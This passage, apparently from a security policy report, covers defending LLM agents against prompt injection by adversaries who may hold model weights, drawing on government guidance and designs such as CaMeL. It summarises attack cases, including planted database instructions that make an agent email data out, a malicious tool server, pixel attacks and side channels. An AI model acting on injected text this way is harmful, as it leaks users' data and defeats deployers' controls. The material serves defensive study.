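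NSA's 2024 guidance recommends validating and sanitising all inputs to reduce the risk of malicious ones, including prompt injections. Input validation can mean removing suspicious passages from free text or restricting an input to a fixed format. Removing passages has the same weakness as a filter, since an attacker can look for wording that survives. Restricting the format is much stronger. If a field accepts only an eight-digit licence number, ordinary software can reject everything else, even from an adversary who has the weights, and eight digits leave no room for an instruction to the model.

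Software can also validate the requests a model sends to its tools. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide to a widely used standard for connecting AI systems to tools, recommends checking every request against a defined format, expected ranges and the context in which the tool will use it. Context matters because a valid value can still be harmful. NSA gives the example of a mathematics assistant whose input and answer look correct while an attacker uses a separate setting to make it read or write files. In the licensing authority's case, an eight-digit number could have the right format but belong to another applicant, so the software should also check that it matches the account that submitted the document.

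Applicants send letters and reports, so the authority can't turn every document into fixed fields. But it can collect the name, licence number and type of application through the form, and give the model free text only where necessary. The UK NCSC's machine learning principles support this kind of design, with rule-based controls, such as if-then rules, outside the model. The rules can be public because they reject anything that breaks them, even when an attacker knows what they are.

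### Controls that rely on neither

Network isolation works against a practised attacker because a firewall applies its rules to connections regardless of the wording in any document. If the triage assistant can reach only the case system and the email server, a hijacked assistant can't send files directly to a computer the adversary controls. NSA's guide to MCP recommends an outgoing proxy, a program that checks connections as they leave and permits only specific addresses and methods of access. It also recommends running each tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops the tool from reaching the rest of the machine. Willison also favours sandboxes, restricted network connections and keeping credentials out of an agent's reach.

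The permitted connections are the weak point. The triage assistant has to email applicants, and an adversary could manipulate it into including somebody else's data. NSA also recommends software that scans outgoing messages for sensitive data, but this may catch a plain copy of a case file and miss the same facts in different words. As with any other filter, an adversary who has a copy of the scanner can practise against it. The authority would get more certainty by having ordinary software write the acknowledgement from a template and send it only to the address on the application.

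Access control doesn't depend on the model either. NSA's 2024 guidance recommends basing permissions on people's jobs or, preferably, on a wider set of attributes, which might include their device and location. It also calls for multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. An adversary who has the weights still can't log in as an administrator to change the system prompt or switch off the filters. But the authority's public form accepts documents from any applicant, so access control can't keep malicious documents out. It protects internal systems better because the authority knows everyone who may send input, although staff can still forward documents written by outsiders. The assistant's own permissions, covered in the next section, determine what it may do with such documents.

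Human approval can still work after a model is stolen because the adversary has no copy of the approver to test attacks on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring prior approval for high-impact actions and having designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need it. Otherwise, an adversary could use an input tested on the stolen model to persuade the agent that approval is unnecessary. DSIT adds that an organisation relying on human oversight to control a risk must also build and maintain the technical measures that make the oversight work.

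Approval has to cover each action, not just the tool that performs it. NSA's guide to MCP warns that an approved tool may later gain new abilities without new approval. In one demonstration, researchers connected a malicious server to an assistant that could read WhatsApp messages. The server showed a harmless instruction when the user installed it and switched to a malicious one after its second use. An official who approved only the installation would have had no chance to stop the attack.

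If the assistant writes its own approval requests, an adversary with a copy of the model can also test documents to find one that makes it both propose a harmful action and describe that action as routine. The reviewer should therefore get the important facts, such as the file's name and the address it would be sent to, from ordinary software, and treat the model's explanation as unverified.

People also stop reading carefully if they have to approve everything. At 30 seconds each, approving 1,000 acknowledgement emails a day would take one person more than eight hours. The authority would do better to rely on the template for those emails and require approval only when the assistant tries to send a case file outside the organisation, which should be rare enough for somebody to open the file and check it.

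## Limiting what a deceived model may do

If the licensing authority's assistant has no permission to delete case files, an adversary with a copy of the model cannot find a document that makes the assistant delete a file, however long they practise. Ordinary software enforces the rule by checking the action, regardless of the wording that led to it. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the permissions its task requires. It is the main design practice in the agencies' guidance that works without keeping the model secret.

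### The inherently confusable deputy

David C set out the reasoning for the NCSC in December 2025, starting with an older attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose a web page asks for a surname and pastes the answer into a command that looks it up. An attacker can type a surname followed by another command, and the database may carry it out. The proper fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the surname separately so that the database never treats the surname as a command.

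No equivalent fix exists for a language model, because it takes in commands and data as one stream of text and only predicts the next token. Putting markers around the untrusted text makes an attack harder but does not truly separate that text from the commands.

David C therefore prefers to think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using permissions they lack themselves. For example, a print service that can read every file might print a confidential one for a user who could not open it. Programmers can fix this by making the service check the user's permissions first. He calls a language model "inherently confusable" because he thinks no fix will remove the weakness, so a deployer has to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

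In his account, a successful injection is as bad as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The most important safeguards are therefore deterministic ones outside the model, which restrict what the system can do and always give the same answer to the same request. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

His first step is partly a prediction. He writes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, though models have become harder to deceive. But the advice on permissions depends only on the much weaker premise that a determined adversary will sometimes succeed. An adversary who has the deployed model's weights and can search for attacks privately is the most likely to succeed. Better training makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't change the damage each one can do.

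David C also considers the problem urgent because he fears organisations will repeat the history of SQL injection as they build language models into most of their software. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few had protected. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

### Dropping to the author's permissions

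The post repeats a design rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who emails a department has no right to use its payment system, so a model reading the stranger's email should have no such right either.

If the model reads material from several authors at once, the rule extends naturally to

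allowed actions = A ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₖ

A is the set of actions the agent's task requires, Pᵢ is the set of actions that author i may take, and ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in every set. While the licensing assistant reads one applicant's letter, it could look up the status of that applicant's case but could not open anyone else's file. Even an applicant who deceived the model completely would gain only what they could have had by asking.

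A deployer has to settle some details before the rule works:

- The lower privileges must last as long as the model can still see the text. The safest arrangement is a fresh session for each document, with no shared memory that could carry an instruction from one applicant's letter into another's case.
- If a member of staff forwards an outsider's email, the outsider's privileges should apply to it.
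- An adversary can fake a sender's address, so software should send replies to the address on file.

The rule restricts some useful tasks. An agent that compares two rival bids can't send its comparison to either bidder, because neither may see the other's prices. It can still write a comparison for staff, who then have to treat it with suspicion. Designs that separate trusted from untrusted data try to restore some of the lost functionality.

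### The six agencies' guidance on agents

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies state that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. This is close to David C's point about tools.

Their main example is a procurement agent. An organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files to avoid delays, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to trust its outputs. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all the agent's privileges, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. This attacker did not need to study the model. Narrower permissions would have limited the loss whether the attack came through the tool or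 through a carefully prepared email.

The agencies' first remedy is to give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. A registry lists every approved agent, and other systems refuse any agent not on it. A deployer can then give each agent different permissions and switch one off without stopping the rest. Separate identities don't reveal deception, because a deceived agent is still the genuine agent and presents valid keys. The agencies also suggest making agents prove that they are running unmodified code, but a deceived agent would pass that test too.

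The agencies also recommend checking permission at every call. In a second scenario, an agent that handles customer support requests relies on permission decisions it stored at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component uses those old decisions to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Under the agencies' recommendations, a central point would check each request afresh, and the agent would receive credentials for powerful actions only when it needs them and only until the job is done.

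Frequent permission checks are useful only if they are specific enough. If a check covers only whether the procurement agent may approve payments, the result will be the same every time. The check can refuse a payment if it considers the particular payment, the supplier, and whether the agent is reading that supplier's email at the time. The software has to take those facts from the payment and mail systems, not from the model.

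Isolation limits how far a compromise spreads. The agencies advise putting high-risk agents in separate domains and dividing functions among agents, with strict controls on what one may pass to the next. If agent A fully trusts agent B, an adversary who deceives B may get A's permissions as well. Agents should also not be able to change their own privileges, and any authority they delegate should expire after a set time.

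Some deceptions will succeed anyway, so it matters whether the agent's actions can be undone. The agencies want deployers to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to be able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. Restoring the agent doesn't recall a payment or an email it has already sent. A deployer can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If a change to a supplier's bank details takes effect after three working days and the system notifies the old contact at once, the real supplier has time to object.

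The agencies want a person to approve actions such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by several agents and a person when the stakes are high. The extra agents add little protection if they all run on the stolen model.

The agencies' broadest advice is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also ask organisations to consider whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since simplifying or abolishing the process may be safer. Where an agent is suitable, they recommend starting with little access and adding more as experience grows.

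The guidance does not mention model weights or their theft. It does cover stolen agent keys, which let an attacker use the agent's tools without deceiving the model. A deployer who assumes the weights have been stolen can still follow almost all of the advice on permissions as written, because it does not depend on what the attacker knows about the model. The exception is the advice to expand permissions gradually. Six months without an incident may show that the agent is reliable in ordinary use, but they are poor evidence that it can withstand an adversary who is still practising on a private copy, so each new permission needs its own estimate of the worst loss it could cause.

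### NIST's draft overlays

The agencies' advice is general, and an assessor would find it hard to mark parts of it as done or not done. NIST is working on more precise guidance, in the form of overlays that adapt its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, to particular kinds of system. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explain in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* that NIST develops an overlay by choosing a use case, assessing the risks that AI adds, selecting and adjusting controls for those risks, and looking for gaps between these controls and the ones an organisation already has.

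NIST's security control overlays for AI agents do not exist yet. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an outline for predictive AI. NIST plans to cover agents in the last of five volumes and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, renamed on 20 October, still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes these systems as pursuing complex goals with limited human supervision. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes Guide for AI Security Control Overlays* gives a simpler example from the 2025 concept paper, an office assistant that creates calendar entries.

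In the predictive outline, NIST already extends control AC-06, Least Privilege, to "non-human identities", including AI agents. It asks organisations to consider unique, unshared identities for the services that train, run and monitor a model, and to restrict each service account to specific data, model files and computers. This agrees with the six agencies' advice and gives an assessor a control number to test against.

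NIST's outline goes further on stolen models than the agencies do. Its entry on preventing exfiltration, SC-07(10), warns that leaked information about a model can lead to more sophisticated attacks. The entry aims to stop the leak and does not cover deployers whose model has already leaked or was public from the start. SC-07(10) is also outside NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, so an organisation that has implemented only that set may not have it.

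It would also be a mistake for NIST to copy its SI-03(08) entry into the agent volume. In that entry, NIST proposes checking inputs for system-level commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This is reasonable for a predictive model that takes sensor readings, because a command looks nothing like a temperature. But David C had warned a month earlier that the comparison is dangerous for language models, because a malicious instruction can look like any other sentence.

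NIST and the six agencies also have different systems in mind. NIST assumes that the AI systems are of moderate impact, which in US federal standards means that a security failure could do serious harm, though it plans to revisit this assumption. The six agencies would limit agents to low-risk work. A department that follows both could have NIST's detailed controls for agents that the six agencies tell it not to deploy.

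The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed filings to NIST on securing agents and found that an agent-specific overlay was among the most repeated requests, along with a deterministic layer to enforce policy, narrowly scoped credentials, and least privilege across tools. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. NIST builds its overlays by matching controls to the attacks in such a classification, so the draft may be a step towards the agent overlay. In *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, Kervin (2026) reports new Canadian federal recommendations on restricting agents' access and limiting the damage when something goes wrong.

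### A procurement agent that reads outside email

A department can apply the NCSC's argument now, with a list of an agent's tools and some arithmetic. In this example, which uses invented figures, a procurement agent reads a mailbox where suppliers send questions, bids and invoices. The department assumes that an adversary's email always deceives the agent and that staff notice after one working day. It then works out what the adversary could do through each tool.

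| Tool | Worst use | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve invoices of up to £20,000, at most 50 a day | Pay 50 false invoices from a registered supplier | £1,000,000 |
| Change suppliers' bank details | Divert a day's genuine payments | £600,000 |
| Edit contract records | Raise the prices the department pays | £400,000 |
| Search all contracts and bids | Collect rivals' bids and email them to the adversary | £2,000,000 |
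| Send email to any address | Place false orders in the department's name | £50,000 |
| **Total** | | **£4,050,000** |

The department then removes one permission at a time and recalculates.

| Change | Loss removed | Worst loss left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | £4,050,000 |
| The agent can reply only to the supplier whose email it is reading | £45,000 | £4,005,000 |
| Staff change bank details, after phoning a number already on file | £600,000 | £3,405,000 |
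| Contract records become read-only | £400,000 | £3,005,000 |
| The agent prepares payments and staff approve them | £1,000,000 | £2,005,000 |
| The agent sees only that supplier's own files and emails | £2,000,000 | £5,000 |

Restricting who can receive the agent's email saves only £45,000, because the adversary may be a registered supplier, and the agent could still send them their rivals' bids in an ordinary reply. The leak requires one tool to read the bids and another to send them, and when the adversary is a supplier, only the limit on reading stops it. The last £5,000 is the cost of a misleading reply that the department later has to disown, such as a promise to accept a price.

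Willison and Bista's rule would have led to most of these changes. A supplier may not approve its own invoice, rewrite a contract or read a rival's bid, so an agent reading the supplier's email may not either. The rule would still have let the agent change the supplier's bank details, because a supplier is entitled to change its own. An adversary can pose as the supplier, so that permission needs a check on who is asking.

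None of these figures depends on whether the adversary has the weights, because the department has already assumed that every attack works. They do show how much a theft would matter. With the earlier formula and the same invented inputs (a 10% chance that the adversary has the weights, two attacks a year and a 30-point rise in the success rate), the extra expected loss is

0.1 × 2 × 0.3 × £4,050,000 = £243,000 a year

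with every permission in place, and £300 a year after the changes. Guarding the weights more closely could never save more than those sums, so the department can compare them with the price of a better vault.

The £5,000 figure holds only if the list of tools is complete and the software reliably enforces the limits. If the agent's account can also reach an old finance system that nobody listed, the adversary may find it. The loss can also recur every day until somebody notices.

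### Lost usefulness

The title of Townsend (2026), *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, suggests that security chiefs already face this trade-off. The six agencies tell organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

The procurement office can put a price on what it gives up. Suppose the restricted agent saves staff 12 fewer hours a week than the unrestricted one, at £25 an hour. That costs £15,600 a year, while the changes cut the worst loss by £4,045,000. They are worth making if the yearly chance of a worst-case attack is above

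15,600 / 4,045,000 = 0.39%

or about once in 260 years. Few departments could be confident that their risk is lower than that, especially with a public base model. The result would be different for an agent whose worst mistake costs £10,000, where removing permissions could easily cost more than it saves.

Permission limits also help in incidents that no adversary caused, the subject of NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Removing an agent's permission to approve payments prevents it from approving a wrong one, whether or not an attacker is involved, so the department need not justify the whole cost of the limits by the threat of attack.

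### Tired reviewers

The second table assumed that staff catch every false invoice, and they won't. Suppose a reviewer independently misses each one with probability r, and the department stops the agent as soon as the reviewer catches one. The chance that exactly j false invoices get through first is rʲ(1 − r), which gives an average of

r / (1 − r)

An alert reviewer who misses 5% of false invoices lets through an average of 0.05 before catching one, a loss of about £1,050 at £20,000 per invoice. A reviewer who misses half lets through an average of one, which costs £20,000. A reviewer who has approved thousands of genuine invoices and now misses 90% of false ones lets through an average of nine, which costs £180,000. Requiring approval is still far better than letting the agent pay by itself, but its value falls quickly as the reviewer's attention fades. The six agencies warn that agents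 can work faster than people can monitor them, so attention is likely to fade.

As with the licensing authority's emails, the remedy is to send the reviewer fewer cases. Reviewing 50 invoices a day at three minutes each takes two and a half hours. If 40 of them are for less than £500, the department could let the agent approve those, with software capping the total at £10,000 a day. The reviewer would then have 10 invoices to check, which would take half an hour. The worst loss through the agent's own permissions would rise from £5,000 to £15,000 a day, and the adversary couldn't get round the cap by splitting a large false invoice into small ones.

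### "Low-risk only" and defence

The six agencies begin their guidance by saying that agents increasingly operate in defence and "support mission-critical capabilities". A few paragraphs later, they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a web edition last changed in September, opens the same way. The agencies do not explain how organisations that already use agents in critical systems should follow the low-risk advice. Their rules for high-stakes actions suggest they expect many organisations not to follow it.

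Part of the difficulty is that the advice rates risk by task, while the damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent has the seemingly routine task of installing software updates but can write to any file on the organisation's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The department's changes cut the procurement agent's worst loss from £4,050,000 to £5,000 without changing its job. A deployer can therefore bring some agents within the "low-risk" advice by removing permissions while keeping the task.

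This won't work where the dangerous permission is the purpose of the agent. Suppose an army uses an agent to reroute supply convoys based on field reports. An enemy who can plant a false report could send a convoy into an ambush, but an agent that can't change routes is no use for the job. If the agent proposes five changes a day, an officer can check each one against a source the enemy does not control, but if it proposes 500, the officer will approve most of them unread. At that volume, the army could have software accept only routes that staff have already judged safe, or it could leave the language model out of the decision, as David C advises when a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

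## Treating the model's output as untrusted

A department can't remove every dangerous permission, because an agent that answers letters has to be able to send email. But the department can have ordinary software, rather than the model, decide which data goes into each action. That software treats anything a model writes after reading outside text as if the adversary had written it.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

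### One request, step by step

CaMeL builds on a design with two language models that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model can use tools, and outside text goes only to the quarantined model, which has no tools. When a task requires something from an email, the privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by a label, such as "summary 1", without receiving the text itself.

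*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in Willison's design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

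CaMeL fixes this by recording where each value came from. Here is how it would handle a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model, or planner, reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language: fetch the last email, get an address from it, send the reminder there.
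2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the contents as untrusted.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and asks for an address. It accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
4. The address gets the untrusted label too, because it came from the email. The subject and body of the reminder came from the planner's program, so they are trusted.
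5. Before the email tool runs, the interpreter checks a policy, which allows sending only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is already on the user's list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

If the last email gives a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may return it, but the interpreter will stop at step 5. The email also can't add a step, such as forwarding the whole inbox, because the planner finished the program before the interpreter fetched the email.

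The labels record a value's sources and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain. Security engineers call this information-flow tracking. When a program computes a value z from several others, the usual rules are

sources(z) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)

readers(z) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

If a summary draws on a note that Ann and Bob may read and a file that Bob and Carol may read, it can therefore go only to Bob. This resembles the earlier rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. But CaMeL restricts each value, not the whole session, so an agent can read a stranger's email and still send a colleague an unrelated reminder.

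### Why a copy of the model should not help

Let u be the user's request, P(u) the program the planner writes from it, and q everything the quarantined model returns while the program runs. The guarantee has the form

for every possible q: actions taken ⊆ (steps in P(u)) ∩ (actions the policy allows)

An adversary with the quarantined model's weights can search privately for a document that makes the model output a particular q. That search could defeat a filter, but it does not weaken this guarantee, which covers every q, including one the adversary typed in directly.

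*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes this kind of reasoning with a noninterference theorem, which limits how changes to inputs can affect outputs. In its CaMeL-style example, an injected prompt cannot change the subject or body of the email the agent sends.

The same reasoning makes the enforcement software easy to test. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the model. They waited for the agent's first legitimate tool call, inserted the attacker's call immediately after it, and checked how their enforcement software responded. This kind of test doesn't require the model's weights or any skill at deceiving models.

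The licensing authority could go further. Its assistant does the same job for every document, so programmers can write the program instead of leaving that to a model, and attackers then have no planner to deceive. If the model may return only one of eight queues and one of three levels of urgency, it has 24 possible outputs. An assessor can feed all 24 into the rest of the system and check the results. The worst result should be an application in the wrong queue with the wrong priority, and practice on a stolen copy of the model could not make it worse. The assistant's written summaries need separate treatment because nobody can list every possible summary.

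### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee does not cover a planner that reads the adversary's text. If a user pastes part of a malicious web page into a request, the system will treat it as the user's own words. An adversary with the planner's weights can prepare text for this situation.

The same thing can happen when agents give each other instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers hid an instruction in the database. The first two agents handled the text safely, but the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the request as coming from its user and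 added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The researchers' solution sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0.0% with the separate channels. A buyer might find the 0.2% too reassuring, because it comes from a test set. An adversary who knew that the agents pasted text into each other's requests would target that weakness in every attack.

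The labels also have to be right. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that FIDES, a similar system, treats a value left unlabelled by mistake as trusted. Treating unlabelled values as untrusted by default is safer, although it will block more legitimate work.

If a language model writes the security policy, an attacker can try to manipulate that model too. Progent, another protective system, checks the name and arguments of each tool call against rules, but by default a language model can update those rules as the agent works. Narisetty and colleagues tested an attack that presented the malicious action as a necessary step the user had already authorised, hoping the model would loosen the rules. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no protection and 4.2% with Progent, while the attack tailored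 to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers had the model's weights because they ran it themselves, but they did not try a gradient search. Their result therefore doesn't cover an adversary who uses a copy of the model to search for wording that works. A deployer can avoid this risk by having people write the rules, or by locking them before the agent reads any outside content.

Finally, information can leak through a program's behaviour. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such side channels against their own system. One uses errors the attacker triggers. For instance, a program might fail if a private record contains a certain digit and otherwise continue to a step the attacker can see. Each run then gives the attacker one yes-or-no answer, and 27 answers are enough to identify an eight-digit licence number, since 2²⁷ is more than 100 million.

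### How much useful work is lost

Most of the measurements use AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in simulated applications. The version that CaMeL's designers used has 629 attack cases. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. These figures come from a revised version of the paper; the first version, from March 2025, gave 67%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, making each task slower and more expensive.

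A later test in *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, was much less favourable to CaMeL. Run through an adapter, CaMeL's published code stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. SecureClaw and Progent each solved 59, and let through 4 and 24 attacks respectively. The adapter may explain some of the difference from CaMeL's original results, so a department would do better to measure the loss in completed tasks on its own work than to rely on either figure.

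*SPA* (2026), which describes a system for agents that remember earlier requests, shows where such losses can come from. Four of 949 attacks succeeded without information-flow control. Turning it on stopped all four, but cut the share of tasks solved from 53% to 29%. The check stopped about 53% of trials, typically because the plan used data from an untrusted source in an action that required trusted data. Much ordinary office work involves doing this, such as paying an invoice using the amount and account number in a document somebody else wrote.

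Simple rules can also make a system less useful. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of approved payees reduced the share of banking tasks solved from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The loss may be greater on longer tasks. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a 0% result for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a test with more open-ended tasks, and suggests that CaMeL can't handle work that develops beyond the initial request.

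Some designs recover part of the loss. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a 2026 paper on systems with many agents, finds that giving sensitive tools only to particular agents can reduce the loss. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that helps an agent find a permitted way to continue after the policy blocks a step. In one set of tests, none of 720 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 64% to 77% of their tasks.

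The attack figures are weaker evidence than the usefulness figures. The APPA paper leaves out AgentDojo because the newest models resist its standard attacks without any protection, so a perfect score there may be little evidence that the defence works. Even if the attacks were independent samples of what an adversary might try, 0 successes in 629 would only show that the true rate was probably below about 0.5%. The argument about every possible q is a stronger reason to trust CaMeL, and an assessor should spend more time checking its conditions than repeating the standard attacks.

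### Six design patterns

A department that finds CaMeL too complicated can choose something simpler. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares six patterns, including CaMeL's. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger harmful actions. The researchers, some of whom helped design CaMeL, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so all six patterns restrict what the agent can do.

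| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still achieve | What the deployer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The wrong choice from the list | Requests that nobody thought to list |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside data | False contents in those calls, such as the text of an email | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds |
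| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A wrong answer about the attacker's own document | Work that involves reading documents together |
| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | False text or values from the quarantined model | A planner that can react to what documents contain |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | False values, within the limits of any policy | Steps that the planner could not foresee |
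| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | A bad choice of query at the first step | Replies that take account of the user's exact wording |

Fixing the plan in advance does not always prevent an attack. In one of the researchers' case studies, an assistant that tidies a user's files commits to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Injected text could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive. With map-reduce, a separate copy of the model looks at each file and returns one of a few categories, so a malicious file can affect only how the assistant treats that file.

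Map-reduce suits the licensing authority, which can sort each application separately. It would suit the procurement office less well when staff want to compare bids. The office could have the model extract a price and delivery date from each bid, then use ordinary software to build the comparison. A false price in one bid would then appear under that supplier's name and could not change a rival's figures.

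All the patterns are safer when software validates the model's output as strictly as its tool requests. Free text is harder to validate because it can contain links or invisible characters that carry confidential data. Some chat windows automatically load images from the web. If a deceived model puts confidential data in an image's address, loading the image sends the data out without the user clicking anything. Software can remove links, remote images and invisible characters from every answer, but a secret written in ordinary words may still get through.

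### The German and French principles

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI wrote a joint paper in 2025 that applies zero trust to language-model systems. A university database entry, Uniandes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, lists the paper's six principles: authentication and authorisation; restrictions on input and output; sandboxing; monitoring, reporting and control; threat intelligence; and awareness. The agencies include evasion and privacy attacks among the risks, and a copy of the weights helps an attacker with both.

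The principles are voluntary and do not prescribe particular technologies. The summary from the French agency ANSSI, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), recommends limiting the system's access rights, making its decisions transparent and having people supervise critical ones. A department could cite the principle on input and output when it asks a supplier for one of the six patterns. But the supplier could claim that a filter meets the principle, and an adversary can practise against a filter. The contract should therefore state that ordinary software must enforce the restriction.

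### Harmful actions that the policy allows

The interpreter stops only what its policy forbids. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated an attacker who splits a payment into smaller ones. The attack always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total, and never when it had one. In another simulation, the system asked a person for approval only when the amount was large or the payee was new. Attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and about four-fifths of those successes came from actions that the policy allowed without asking anybody, so better reviewers would not have stopped them.

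An adversary doesn't need the model to find such gaps, because the policy isn't stored in the model's weights. They may be able to learn the payment limit from a published procurement manual. A deployer should therefore read the policy as an adversary would and work out the most damaging sequence of actions it permits, as the procurement office did with its list of tools.

CaMeL also checks each tool call as it happens, which makes some rules hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues, two of whom work at Norway's defence research establishment, give the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to be resolved or escalated before an agent finishes. An agent breaks that rule by omitting a call, so no single call violates it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole program before any tool runs and sends it back to the planner if some path through it would break a rule.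 It occasionally rejects a safe program because it simplifies loops, but it can find a missing approval before the agent takes any action.

Somebody has to write these rules and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that this is a burden, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, writes that he has trouble thinking through such policies. A department with one agent and five tools can probably manage it. One that lets every team connect its own tools will find it much harder, and a single forgotten rule may be enough for an attack to succeed.

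### Summaries that mislead a reader

These designs control actions but do little about false text that a person reads and believes. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers exclude this problem. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a similar system blocked every AgentDojo injection except one. The user had asked the agent to book one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, with the planted recommendation included. The researchers reasonably blame the benchmark's scoring, since the policy allows users to see public reviews. But a user who trusted the agent might have changed the booking.

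An applicant with the weights of the licensing authority's model could test versions of a letter on it until the summary stated that the applicant had already passed an identity check. The summary would have the correct label, so the interpreter would correctly allow a caseworker to read it. As with approval requests, the caseworker should get such facts from the case system, not the model, and should read the original letter before any decision that matters.

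### When the output is the product

Some agents operate by reading a screen and clicking, so a misreading can directly cause a wrong action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planner writes a program that covers every expected situation, with about 40 branches on average, and a quarantined vision model identifies what is on the screen. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of everyday computer tasks.

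An attacker could not add steps to the program but could influence which branch it took. In one attack, the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it. In another, they made small changes to the advertisement's pixels so that the vision model returned a false but plausible location. They chose these changes using gradients, which an adversary with the weights can also compute. The policy can't easily prevent these attacks, because the same click might close a notice or open a malicious site.

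The difficulty is complete for a system that only classifies things. Suppose a model examines camera images at a military base and reports "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The software can insist on one of those two answers, but the adversary wants "no vehicle", which is a valid one. The worst loss is

worst loss = max over allowed outputs q of loss(q)

and for this system it is the full cost of a missed vehicle. A malware scanner or a fraud score has the same problem. Separating planning from data doesn't help, because the system has no plan to protect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that deceptive images remain an open problem after more than a decade of research.

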